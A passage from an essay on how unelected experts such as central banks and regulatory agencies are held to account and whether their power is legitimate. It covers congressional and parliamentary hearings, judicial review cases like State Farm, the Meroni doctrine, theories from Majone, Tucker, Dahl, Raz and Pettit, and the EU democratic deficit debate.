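| Who chooses the inflation figure? | The Treasury | The Fed | The ECB |
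| Does it publish individual votes? | Yes, with the decision | Yes, with the decision | No |
| When does its account of the meeting appear? | With the decision | After three weeks | After about four weeks |
| Who questions its head regularly? | House of Commons Treasury Committee | One committee in each house of Congress | A European Parliament committee |
| May public auditors judge its interest rates? | No | No | No |
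| May its head serve another term? | No | Yes, as chair | No |

The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year, after submitting a written report. The ECB's president appears four times a year before the European Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs, in hearings known as the Monetary Dialogue. The ECB keeps individual votes private partly because most members of its governing council head national central banks, and their governments might punish them for voting in the interest of the whole euro area. As a result, the Parliament has no record of individual votes like the one in the Bank of England's minutes.

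Public auditors check how central banks run themselves and spend money, but the law usually bars them from reviewing monetary policy. When Congress let its auditors examine the Fed in 1978, it excluded decisions on interest rates. Some members of Congress have since proposed "Audit the Fed" bills to remove the exclusion. The Fed's defenders object that Congress could then order an investigation after every unpopular rate increase, which would put pressure on the next decision.

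### The quality of the questions

At a hearing, Bovens's forum can question the actor, so how well hearings hold an insulated body to account depends a good deal on what politicians ask. In *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* (2013), Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey used software to analyse transcripts of congressional hearings and the Fed's own policy meetings from 1976 to 2008. She found that the Fed's policymakers argued about policy and tried to change one another's minds, while members of Congress were relatively passive on the details.

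The tone of the questioning also depends on things unrelated to interest rates. *Yellin' at Yellen* (Bisbee, Fraccaroli and Kern, 2022) used congressional hearings from 2001 to 2020 to compare how the same legislators treated Janet Yellen, the only woman to have chaired the Fed, and the men who chaired it before and after her. The legislators interrupted Yellen more and spoke to her more aggressively. *Ideology and Monetary Policy* (Fraccaroli and colleagues, 2022) found that at the ECB's hearings, a party's attitude to European integration predicted its members' tone better than its place on the left–right scale. A hostile question can be a good one, but a central banker would learn little about policy from hostility that depends on the chair's sex or the questioner's view of the EU.

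The format of hearings also affects how closely members can question officials. The European Parliament's committee has about sixty members, so each gets a few minutes at most and can seldom pursue an evasive answer, while the British Treasury Committee has eleven. In a later book on the British Parliament's committees, Schonhardt-Bailey found less partisanship in hearings on monetary policy than in those on taxes and spending, so weak questioning isn't inevitable.

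Disclosure can also change behaviour before anybody asks a question. Until 1993, most members of the Fed's rate-setting committee did not know that the Fed kept transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Hansen, McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) found some of the same conformity among less experienced members, but also signs that those members prepared more thoroughly. By their measure of influence on the discussion, the gain from better preparation was larger than the loss from conformity.

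### One car safety rule

An American agency that regulates cars or medicines is subject to different controls, many of which depend on the courts. One car safety rule went through nearly all of them.

An agency is held to account first through the statute that gives it power. Congress may delegate rule-making only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, a test the Supreme Court laid down in 1928. In 1966, for example, Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to issue car safety standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and used objective terms. This left the department to decide how much safety was worth paying for. The test is easy to pass, and the Court has not struck down a statute under it since 1935. In The Regulatory Review, Tucker complains that judges have turned "intelligible principle" into a term of art that citizens find opaque.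 Caputo notes that the Court is stricter on "major questions", those of unusual importance, where it expects Congress to delegate very explicitly.

In 1977 the department ordered car manufacturers to install either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. To make such a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and then publish the final version with its reasons, a process called notice and comment.

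Inviting comments is consultation on Bovens's definition, but it becomes part of accountability because a court may later ask whether the agency dealt with the important ones. In 1977, for instance, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration rule that required whitefish smokers to heat their fish to a certain temperature to prevent botulism. The agency had not disclosed the scientific studies it relied on or answered a comment that the required heat would make the fish unsaleable.

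A new administration took office in 1981 and withdrew the car rule before it came into force. It reasoned that the rule might save few lives, because manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all new cars and owners could easily detach them. Insurers, who had to pay for injuries, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the withdrawal unlawful because the agency had not discussed requiring airbags, an obvious alternative if automatic belts did not work. The judges could see this gap in the agency's reasoning without knowing whether airbags were worth the money.

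Lawyers call this kind of scrutiny hard look review. It depends on a principle from the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, that a court must judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave when making it. Without this principle, an agency could decide first and leave its lawyers to find a justification if somebody sued. The Court refused to consider several arguments that the manufacturers' lawyers offered against an airbag requirement, because the agency had never made them.

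The insurers' victory was incomplete, because the Court returned the matter to the agency, which could still withdraw the rule again if it gave better reasons. In 1984 the department issued a new rule requiring automatic protection, but promised to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population made wearing seat belts compulsory. Schuck and Elliott, in *To the Chevron Station* (1990), found that challengers won major changes in about 40% of the cases that appeals courts sent back to agencies. Judicial review can therefore change what an agency decides as well as how it explains the decision, although in most of those cases the agency's position changed little.

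Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear passage in its own statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. Agencies still have some latitude over facts and over choices that a statute expressly leaves to them. Judges are experienced at interpreting statutes, but federal judges are also unelected, and Tucker had warned that without deference they would impose their own policy.

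Under a 1974 law, the two houses of Congress could have vetoed the 1977 rule without the president's agreement, but they did not. The Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), one day before it decided *State Farm*. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can still cancel a new rule by simple majorities, but only if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. Presidents seldom want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the power is useful mainly just after the White House changes party. Congress cancelled one rule this way before 2017 and sixteen in 2017 and 2018. After a rule is cancelled, the agency may not issue one that is substantially the same unless a new law authorizes it.

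Hardly any of this applies to interest rates. The Fed does not invite public comments before it changes them, and American courts have been very reluctant to review monetary policy. European courts have been somewhat more willing. In *Gauweiler* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an ECB plan to buy government bonds was within the bank's mandate and whether the bank had given adequate reasons for it, and upheld the plan.

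### What an EU agency may be given

EU law also limits which powers an institution can delegate. The limit comes from a 1958 case in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a levy connected with scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run the scheme. The Court of Justice ruled that the Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria. It reasoned that delegating discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy would replace the choices of the body responsible under the treaty with someone else's.

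This Meroni doctrine helps to explain why many EU agencies give advice or draft technical rules that the Commission then adopts. The Court loosened it in 2014, after the United Kingdom challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court allowed the power because the legislation specified when and how the agency could use it, and judges could review each use.

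The power to weigh inflation against unemployment seems to be the kind of discretion that Meroni bars EU institutions from delegating. The ECB still has this power because the member states granted it directly by treaty. The doctrine therefore restricts the EU's minor agencies but not the ECB, which is the EU's most powerful insulated body.

### Overseers who know less than the experts

Most legislators cannot evaluate an airbag study or an inflation forecast. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some scholars conclude from this that experts will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication. Others believe that legislators' extensive oversight prevents this. The two sides disagree about how much an overseer can learn without becoming an expert.

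*State Farm* is an example of learning through procedure. Caputo, who wants to adapt such requirements for AI systems, argues that they can partly make up for an overseer's lack of substantive knowledge. A court that cannot tell whether a decision was correct can still check that the agency looked at the whole record and gave its actual reasons. But officials know what judges look for, and a skilful agency can write an excellent justification for a bad decision.

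Legislators can also rely on the people hurt by a decision to complain about it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this fire-alarm oversight. Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and ways to complain, and responds when they do. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading reports and examining a sample of an agency's decisions. Waiting for alarms saves legislators time and directs them to decisions that someone objects to. A legislature that seems to be ignoring an agency may therefore still have some control over it.

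If complaining is expensive, a complaint can be informative even to a legislator who understands nothing about the rule. Suppose a company would gain $10 million if a court cancelled a rule, and a lawsuit costs $1 million. If a baseless suit succeeds one time in twenty, it brings in $0.5 million on average, which is less than the suit costs, so the company does not sue. If a sound suit succeeds half the time, it brings in $5 million on average, so the company sues. A legislator who hears about the suit can therefore infer that the complaint is probably sound. But a person who loses $200 because of a bad rule will not spend $1 million to challenge it, even if millions of others have lost the same amount.

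In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee examined more than thirty American rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that agencies tended to change the final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that others wanted. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that administrative procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene but do not remove it, and that the procedures sometimes work only because a legislator steps in. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite a series of studies showing that congressional committees also spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, rather than just waiting for complaints.

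Overseers can also use experts to challenge other experts. In July 2026 the three dissenters on the Bank of England's committee argued that raising rates too early would be easier to correct than raising them too late. An MP who wanted to challenge the majority could use their argument. The European Parliament commissions papers from outside economists before its hearings with the ECB. After the inflation of 2021–23, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. His review made twelve recommendations, but also found that the Bank had forecast about as well as other central banks and private British forecasters, as Financial News reports. Such a comparison can show a layperson whether somebody else would have done better, but it cannot reveal an error that the whole profession shares.

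Outcomes are the easiest thing for an outsider to judge. When the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the Bank of England's independence, it noted that inflation had averaged 2.5% since 1997, compared with 7.3% over the previous thirty years, and had been above target for most of the last five years (*Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose*, 2026). Nobody needs an economic model to understand these figures. But shocks move inflation too, so one bad year proves little. A longer average is more informative about the institution, but by the time it is available, many of the people who made the decisions have left.

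### Consequences for decisions and for people

Agencies and central banks face different penalties. A court or Congress can cancel an agency's rule, but the officials who wrote it normally keep their jobs. A parliamentary committee cannot change an interest rate it disagrees with, but it can embarrass the people who set the rate or recommend that Parliament change the framework. The Treasury Committee's inquiry covers the framework, including whether the mechanisms for holding the Bank to account, such as appointments, are the right ones.

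Apart from dismissal, the most direct penalty for a central banker is the loss of a second term. The four outside members of the Bank of England's committee serve for three years, and the chancellor may reappoint them once. A member who wants another term has a reason to explain each vote well, but also to vote as the chancellor would like. The ECB's executive board members serve a single eight-year term, which removes both incentives. It is hard to strengthen accountability through reappointment without weakening insulation.

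A parliamentary committee can prompt an official to resign even when it has no power to dismiss them. In 2017 Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor of the Bank of England, admitted that she had failed to declare her brother's senior position at Barclays, which the Bank helped to supervise. The Treasury Committee reported that her professional competence fell short of the standard the post required, and she resigned the same day. Her case involved a clear rule and simple facts. By contrast, when British inflation peaked in 2022, economists disagreed about how much of it the Bank could have prevented, and nobody on the rate-setting committee resigned over it.

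## By what standard can unelected experts hold public power legitimately?

Accountability concerns how officials use a power, while legitimacy concerns whether they should have it at all. A central banker who publishes every vote and answers every question may therefore still have no right to set the interest rate. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) says that any argument about legitimacy has to establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences. A household with a mortgage had to live with the Bank of England's rate rise in November 2026, and a standard of legitimacy should explain why the household ought to accept it.

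The simplest case for the Bank's legitimacy is that an elected Parliament gave it the job. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, doubts that this is enough, arguing that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an independent body but not their legitimacy. In the seventeenth century, John Locke went further and denied that a legislature could hand over its lawmaking power at all, because the people had only delegated that power to it. Majone notes that long constitutional practice has in effect set aside Locke's rule, even in the United States. Later writers have therefore asked which powers a legislature may hand over, and on what conditions.

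### Efficiency without redistribution

Majone accepts that experts may make policy more efficient, but not that they may redistribute. His condition relies on the idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Follesdal and Hix's *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* summarizes the argument that a majority might spoil such a change by pulling policy towards its own short-term preferences, against the interests of the minority and even its own long-term interests. Social policy requires a judgement about how much it is fair to take from one group for another, and Majone leaves that judgement to elected governments.

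Follesdal and Hix accept the principle but think it covers few policies. They place policies on a continuum, with technical safety standards and court rulings on property near the efficient end and spending programmes such as farm subsidies at the other. Most regulation falls in between. For example, a limit on factory emissions may benefit a country as a whole, but the factory owners lose.

Interest rate decisions also create winners and losers, even if the rate-setters care only about inflation. If lenders pass on a rise of 0.25 percentage points in full, a household with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage pays £500 more interest a year, and a pensioner with £20,000 in savings earns £50 more.

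An elected government could use taxes and benefits to compensate people who lose out from the experts' decisions, which would leave the experts responsible only for efficiency. But it would struggle to identify everyone who lost a job because of a quarter-point rise in interest rates, and it might not want to pay them.

Majone recognizes that an agency's decisions can have effects outside its field, such as the job losses that may follow a merger ruling. When such effects are large, he wants elected politicians to settle the conflict of values, if necessary by overriding the agency in public and under known procedures. An agency is not independent if politicians can override it without consequences for themselves, but it may lose legitimacy if overriding it is too difficult. In Germany, the economics minister can authorize a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has blocked, but must first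 obtain the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission. Ministers seldom authorize such mergers.

This addition answers much of the objection, but it changes the standard. The experts' decisions are now acceptable partly because elected officials could have stopped them.

### Government by the people and for the people

Scharpf draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy (by the people) comes from citizens' participation in decisions, and output legitimacy (for the people) comes from good results. An insulated body has little input legitimacy, so its defenders usually appeal to its results.

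Scharpf doesn't treat good results as a substitute for participation. Government for the people needs courts and individual rights because a majority can want something cruel. It also needs public debate and elections that make officials answer to voters, because officials can serve their own interests.

Results are a poor source of authority once people dispute them. *Political Legitimacy in a Non-optimal Currency Area* (Scharpf, 2013) reports that 57% of Europeans tended to trust the European Union in September 2007, but only 33% did by the end of 2012, after the financial and euro crises. Scharpf sees no obvious change in how democratic the EU's institutions were, and infers that the earlier trust had depended on results.

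The inference is plausible, but the period is an imperfect test because the EU was also imposing spending cuts on some member states by then, so people there had lost influence as well as income. And a survey measures whether people trust an institution, not whether it has a right to govern them.

The need for legitimacy also rises as results get worse. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse*, points out that people who like a decision need no argument for complying with it, while those who must make severe sacrifices need a very strong one. A body that draws its authority from good results therefore has the least authority when it most needs it. Tucker calls it "foolhardy" to rest an institution's legitimacy on continuous success, since every policy sometimes fails badly.

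People may also disagree about which results are good. Suppose one policy would give 2% inflation and 6% unemployment, and another 3% inflation and 5% unemployment. Economists can't determine which is better without a value for λ, the weight on output in the model of inflation bias. Follesdal and Hix add that citizens form their preferences partly by hearing parties argue. If no party has ever campaigned on a question, experts can't simply look up what the public would have wanted.

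### Tucker's Principles for Delegation

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) tries to avoid this problem by letting experts pursue only results that a society has already agreed on. His Principles for Delegation cover whether to insulate a body from both elected branches, how to design it, and when to give it more than one job. Four of the conditions for delegating at all matter most.

| Condition | A task that fails it | Why it fails |
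|---|---|---|
| The public has broadly settled preferences about the purpose | Environmental policy | Voters disagree about how much to give up for it |
| Outsiders can monitor the goal | Bank supervision as usually practised | Supervisors keep a bank's condition secret until it fails |
| Governments have a real problem keeping their promises | Ordinary enforcement of securities law | Politicians gain little by going back on it |
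| The experts make no big choices about distribution or values | Taxes and social security | These choices decide who gets what |

Economic theory gives some support to the condition about settled preferences. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2003) find that politicians tend to be preferable to bureaucrats where the public's future preferences are uncertain.

The need for credible commitment is too broad a standard by itself. Governments also break promises about taxes, so it could justify handing tax policy to an independent agency. The Regulatory Review essay notes that Alan Blinder, the former Fed vice-chair, once suggested delegation on this scale. Tucker's standard rules it out because it bars independent agencies from making big distributive choices.

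Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list, which includes further conditions. The agency's tools must be likely to work, there must be outside experts who can criticize it, and the legislature must be capable of overseeing it. Society must also be able to give officials the esteem that, in Tucker's theory, keeps them loyal to the mandate.

The design rules limit what the agency can do with its power. The legislature sets the goal after public debate, in terms that it understands and can explain. If there are several goals, it ranks them, so that the agency pursues a lower one only after meeting a higher one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, must by law protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise capital, with no ranking among these aims. A president can therefore change its policy by appointing a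 chair who prefers a different aim.

A committee makes the agency's decisions by one person, one vote, and no single politician can choose all its members. The agency may not create crimes, impose ruinous fines or restrict people's liberties more than its goal requires. Politicians may override the agency only if the law openly gives them that power, and they must use it in view of the legislature and the public.

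Tucker also wants lawmakers to settle in advance what happens in an emergency. Suppose the central bank could end a financial panic by buying shares in ordinary companies, a step nobody imagined when Parliament wrote the law. If the law permits the purchase, the bank should first try to consult key elected representatives. If it doesn't, only the legislature, or ministers using powers the legislature has given them, may extend the bank's powers. They must make clear whether the bank will use the new power independently or need political approval each time. No extension may contradict the bank's original purpose, and nobody may suspend its independence informally.

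These rules address a weakness in any delegation based on public agreement. The public can agree to a power only if it has some idea what the power includes, but in a crisis experts may find uses for it that nobody discussed.

The word "big" makes the principles hard to apply. Every change in interest rates redistributes something, and Tucker offers no formula for how much redistribution is too much. He writes in The Regulatory Review that only politics can determine what counts as politics. So legislators must judge whether they are delegating too much, and he thinks they have strong incentives to pass vague mandates and avoid blame. He would like American courts to insist on clear goals for fully independent agencies, but that would give judges, who are also unelected, more power over the experts.

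Agreement can also break down after a delegation has begun, so Tucker gives the legislature the continuing task of deciding whether to maintain, amend or repeal the arrangement.

### Delegating political choices on purpose

Van 't Klooster defends a more permissive view, arguing against the economist Paul Samuelson. In 1964 Samuelson told Congress that American life had no place for a central bank answerable only to its own discretion. Van 't Klooster interprets this as the principle that elected governments must be able to reverse any decision by unelected experts.

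He objects that elected officials are too few, and often know too little, to make every political choice themselves. Applied strictly, the principle would also abolish independent competition authorities. His main objection is that deciding whether to delegate is itself a political choice. A constitutional ban on delegation would take that choice away from voters and their representatives, making government less democratic.

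A government still has to justify what it delegates. Van 't Klooster asks it to weigh the loss of economic sovereignty, meaning its power to achieve its own economic aims, against any improvement in the quality of policy, including how openly and carefully officials make it. If a central bank only sets a short-term interest rate, an elected government that wants more green investment loses little. If the bank also chooses which companies receive cheap credit, the government loses a tool it could have used for that purpose, and the bank's expertise has to bring a larger benefit to make up for the loss.

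The argument depends on whose aims count, and when. A government's aims change once workers have agreed their wages (the problem of time inconsistency), and delegation serves the earlier aims by frustrating the later ones. A new government may also win an election by promising something that the central bank's mandate prevents. Van 't Klooster answers that the legislature has the final judgement, and that voters who dislike the delegation can elect politicians who oppose it. This works only if those politicians can change the law once in office. He rejects Samuelson's principle for individual decisions, but his own argument depends on something like it for the delegation as a whole.

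### Guardians

Plato proposed a more radical arrangement in which the wisest people would rule and nobody else would set the terms of their authority. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and criticized it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that good government takes moral judgement and good character as well as technical knowledge, and that training in one field guarantees neither. An economist may be able to estimate how many jobs would be lost by reducing inflation by one percentage point, but has no special authority to decide how many lost jobs would be acceptable.

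A defender of guardianship can reply that ordinary voters lack moral expertise too. Dahl answered by putting the burden of proof on the guardians. He argued that adults should be presumed the best judges of their own interests unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary, and he doubted that guardians could produce such evidence for a whole population.

Dahl accepted that a people can let experts make even important decisions if it can take the power back, just as a patient who follows a doctor's instructions can find another doctor. He used the word "delegation" only for grants of power that can be revoked. If the people can't revoke the grant, they have alienated the power and no longer govern themselves in that respect. He warned that the boundary is not always sharp and that a delegation can gradually become an alienation. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that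 American decisions about nuclear strategy were already outside democratic control, although nobody had ever voted to hand them to guardians.

This distinction explains why effective revocability matters. A legislature left with only the formal kind has lost most of what Dahl valued in delegation.

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), concedes more to the guardians by granting that some people may know better about moral questions as well as technical ones. He argues that this knowledge still wouldn't entitle them to give orders. A stranger who knows more than you do about nutrition has no right to choose your dinner. Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

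David Estlund thinks authority comes from a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Attempts to pick out the wise fail this test. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but one could reasonably suspect that educated people share some bias that outweighs their learning, even if nobody can yet name that bias. Estlund thinks democracy passes because an equal vote makes no such contestable ranking of citizens and democratic decisions tend to be better than random ones.

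His argument is weaker against a central bank than against Plato, because bank officials can claim authority on the grounds that Parliament put them in charge, not merely that they know economics.

That answer may not satisfy Cristina Lafont. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she objects to arrangements that require citizens to defer blindly, accepting whatever decision-makers choose with no way to examine or influence it. Such citizens cannot regard even good laws as their own. She also doubts that blind deference would produce better results. Many policies work only if people cooperate, and the public may ignore experts who reach the right conclusion without persuading anybody.

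Most people already defer to central banks, since few could check an inflation forecast. This deference need not be blind, because people can rely on journalists, opposition politicians and dissenting committee members to look for mistakes, as long as finding one can lead to a change. Lafont's objection to blind deference applies fully where nobody outside the institution can contest its decisions.

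### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gave the most influential philosophical account of authority that favours experts. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is legitimate for a person if that person would better follow the reasons they already have by accepting its directives as binding than by acting on their own judgement. Philosophers call this the service conception.

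Suppose you want to avoid food poisoning, and a food safety agency judges correctly which products are dangerous 95% of the time, while you do so 80% of the time. If you always follow the agency, you are right 95% of the time, but if you overrule it whenever you disagree, you are following your own judgement and are right only 80% of the time. So Raz held that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons behind it. People who treat it as advice to weigh may lose the benefit of the agency's better judgement.

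This doesn't give experts a general right to rule. Raz thought authority varies with the subject and the person, so a government's drug safety rules might not bind an expert pharmacologist as they bind everyone else. He also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers and gets the total wrong by thousands, you may have to redo the sum to notice. But if exactly one of the numbers is a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, you can see at once that it's wrong, even if the error is tiny. People can reject a directive that is clearly wrong without repeating all the expert's reasoning.

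Raz added further limits in a 2006 essay. On some questions, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. People must also be able to form a reliable belief that the authority meets the test, since otherwise they could obey it only by luck.

Scott Hershovitz objected in 2003 that Raz's service conception neglects how rulers get their power. On that view, a general who seized the central bank and set interest rates well might count as a legitimate authority. A follower of Raz could reply that a people, like a person, should make some decisions for itself. That reply may well be right, but it brings back the question of which decisions those are, which the service conception leaves open.

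### Reasons that everyone can accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the good life, so on fundamental matters they should justify political power with reasons that others could reasonably accept. This standard, which he called public reason, allows common sense and uncontroversial science but excludes appeals to scripture and elaborate economic theories that are in dispute.

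Central banks only partly meet this standard. Nearly anybody could accept the reason that high inflation destroys the savings of people who cannot protect themselves, but not a reason that depends on a contested model of the economy. Rawls applied the requirement only to constitutional questions and basic justice, so a quarter-point rise in interest rates need not meet it, although a decision to put monetary policy permanently beyond the reach of voters probably must.

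Public reason is a standard for how decision-makers justify their decisions, and it doesn't by itself settle who should make them. Rawls's own model of it was the US Supreme Court, whose justices are unelected. People who offer the right kinds of reasons can still reach opposite conclusions, as the Bank of England's committee did when it split five to four, so someone has to have the final vote.

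### The kindly master

Scharpf describes how Thomas Hobbes replaced an older idea of liberty with freedom from interference. Philip Pettit defended the older idea, freedom from domination, in *Republicanism* (1997). A person is dominated when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. An enslaved person whose master is so kind that he never gives an order would be free by Hobbes's standard, but is still dominated because the master could interfere at any moment and the enslaved person can do nothing to prevent it.

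Under Pettit's test, an expert's legitimacy therefore depends on who controls the expert, so good results cannot establish it. Follesdal and Hix make the related point that people ruled by benevolent leaders who answer to nobody have no mechanism that makes those leaders trustworthy, and no assurance that the next ones will be benevolent.

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argued for moving some decisions, such as those on criminal sentencing, further from elected politicians, who are tempted to exploit public anger. A sentencing commission need not dominate anyone if the people control its terms and individuals can contest what it does.

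It is hard to say how much control is enough. Insulation exists to stop people from controlling each decision, so some uncontrolled discretion always remains. Pettit's rough test in *On the People's Terms* (2012) is that people who lose from a decision should be able to regard it as tough luck, with no reason to see it as the work of a hostile will they cannot control. A borrower could see a rate rise as tough luck if the same rules applied to everyone and the voters could change them. But people will disagree about when a decision passes this test, and a legislature cannot use the test to determine exactly how hard it may make the insulation to repeal.

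### Which standards would allow permanent rule?

If good results were enough, an expert who kept producing them could rule permanently. Raz's service conception would also allow this, except on matters that people should decide for themselves. Efficiency would allow it too, since a change without losers leaves nobody with a complaint, but Majone's override excludes it wherever a decision affects other values. Public reason would allow permanent rule only if every citizen could reasonably accept the reasons for denying later generations a choice, and it is hard to think of any such reasons.

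Input legitimacy requires that the power be revocable, because citizens do not participate in a decision merely by inheriting it. Tucker, van 't Klooster, Dahl, Lafont and Pettit also require revocability, to different degrees. For Tucker and van 't Klooster, a legislature must be able to change the arrangement, though a slow procedure may be enough. Dahl and Pettit require more than a legal right to revoke the power, since people who cannot manage without their guardians have not kept control of them. Estlund also rules out permanent government by experts, but he does so because he thinks reasonable people could reject any method of choosing the experts, however short their term.

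Those who judge expert power by its results still have a practical reason to keep it revocable, because an expert may get worse and the public needs a way to find out and respond. This reason weakens as the expert, human or AI, becomes more reliable. Pettit's objection remains just as strong because it doesn't depend on the expert making mistakes.

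## Do existing central banks and agencies suffer a democratic deficit?

Political scientists have argued most persistently about the democratic deficit of the European Union, where an appointed Commission, a court and a central bank make decisions that bind about 450 million people. *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’* (Moravcsik 2002) argues that critics judge the EU against an ideal that no existing democracy meets.

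### Is the fault delegation, or the lack of an opposition?

Moravcsik argued that EU officials had little room to abuse their power. When he wrote, the EU could spend no more than about 1.3% of its members' GDP, and even everyday laws needed at least 74% of the weighted votes of national governments. National administrations carried out most of the rules. Officials had the most freedom in areas such as central banking, constitutional law and prosecution, which national democracies usually insulate too. Voters cared most about health care, education, crime, pensions and taxes, which stayed mainly with national governments. So the EU looked undemocratic largely because it specialized in tasks that democracies tend to delegate anyway.

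He also thought an insulated body may serve the majority better than an elected one. Suppose a tariff on imported shoes costs 60 million people £2 a year each and brings a few shoemakers £80 million. The shoemakers will lobby hard for the tariff, and almost nobody will lobby against it, although the public loses £120 million. A trade official who doesn't need the shoemakers' support can refuse to impose the tariff.

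Moravcsik made an exception for the ECB. He called it more independent of political pressure than any known national central bank, and saw no compelling reason for the difference.

Follesdal and Hix accept that EU policies may be close to what the average voter wants, but object that the EU has no opposition, meaning rival leaders with a rival programme. Voters who dislike a national government's policy can vote for another party and remain loyal to the constitution, but those who dislike the EU's policy have no alternative EU government to choose and may turn against the EU itself. Follesdal and Hix also think Moravcsik has misread voters' indifference. People may ignore an issue because no party has ever campaigned on it.

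In a later exchange published by the Institut Delors (2018), Moravcsik questioned whether more votes would help. Many voters believe the EU strongly affects the issues they care about most, though its effect is modest, and he doubted that binding votes by such voters would produce legitimacy. His critics in the exchange blamed national politics instead. They thought the main parties of left and right no longer differed on how far to free markets, so voters had no real choice at home either.

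Political parties can compete over monetary policy even though no central bank has a shadow committee waiting to replace it. Annelise Riles, a legal scholar and anthropologist, describes a Japanese example in *Financial Citizenship* (2018). In the 2012 election, Shinzo Abe promised to make the Bank of Japan try much harder to end the country's long stagnation. He won and appointed a governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, who shared his aim. Many central bankers were dismayed, and Kuroda failed to reach 2% inflation within two years as planned, but Japanese voters had changed monetary policy through an election. Voters in a single euro country cannot change the ECB's policy this way, because they elect only one of the governments that appoint its leaders, and the bank's mandate is in a treaty that is very hard to change.

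Follesdal and Hix also reject the idea that insulation protects regulators from special interests. Companies heavily lobby the agencies that regulate them, while consumers seldom do. The American evidence supports them, because it shows that agencies revise their rules mostly in the direction business wants. Moravcsik's trade official may resist the shoemakers, but an agency that meets only shoemakers may come to share their view of the industry.

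### Asset purchases

In a 2002 lecture, the economist Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, defended the Bank's independence, arguing that there was no democratic deficit because the government still chose the Bank's objective (published in Friedman and Goodhart's *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank*, 2003). He warned against giving a central bank several objectives because they might conflict, and he thought such conflicts should be settled only through politics.

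This defence became harder to sustain after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Parliament gave the Bank responsibility for financial stability and supervising banks, and neither task has a target as clear as 2% inflation. Central banks also began to use their old powers in new ways, above all by buying assets on a very large scale.

The Bank of England began buying assets in March 2009, when it had cut its interest rate to 0.5% and could not cut it much further. It created new money electronically and used it to buy government bonds, mostly from investors such as pension funds. Heavy buying raises a bond's price, which lowers the return for whoever buys it next. A bond that pays £4 a year returns 4% to someone who pays £100 for it, but only 3.2% to someone who pays £125. Lower returns on bonds make long-term borrowing cheaper throughout the economy. The investors who sold their bonds also had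 cash to spend on shares and other assets, which pushed up the prices of those assets too. By the end of 2021 the Bank held £895 billion of bonds.

Rich people own most of these assets. According to *Central Banks*, the Bank's policy made the poorest tenth of British households an estimated £3,000 wealthier on average, and the wealthiest tenth £350,000 wealthier. The figures come from a 2018 paper by three of the Bank's economists, Bunn, Pugh and Yeates, and cover its interest-rate cuts as well as its purchases. The paper also found that the gains were broadly similar as a share of households' existing wealth.

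Both findings can be true. If everyone's wealth grows by 20%, a household with £5,000 gains £1,000 and a household with £1 million gains £200,000. The richer household is still 200 times as wealthy, so relative inequality does not change, but the gap between them has grown by £199,000.

Estimates of the effect on incomes conflict more directly. Lenza and Slacalek (2018), two ECB economists, found that asset purchases slightly reduced income inequality in the euro area, mainly because poorer people found jobs. Montecino and Epstein (2015) estimated that purchases in the United States modestly increased it, because gains from rising share prices outweighed the benefits of new jobs and cheaper mortgages. Saiki and Frost (2014) also found an increase in Japan. The answer depends on how many jobs the purchases saved, which can only be estimated. Central banks employ many of the researchers who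 study the question, which is a reason to be cautious about reassuring estimates, though not to dismiss them.

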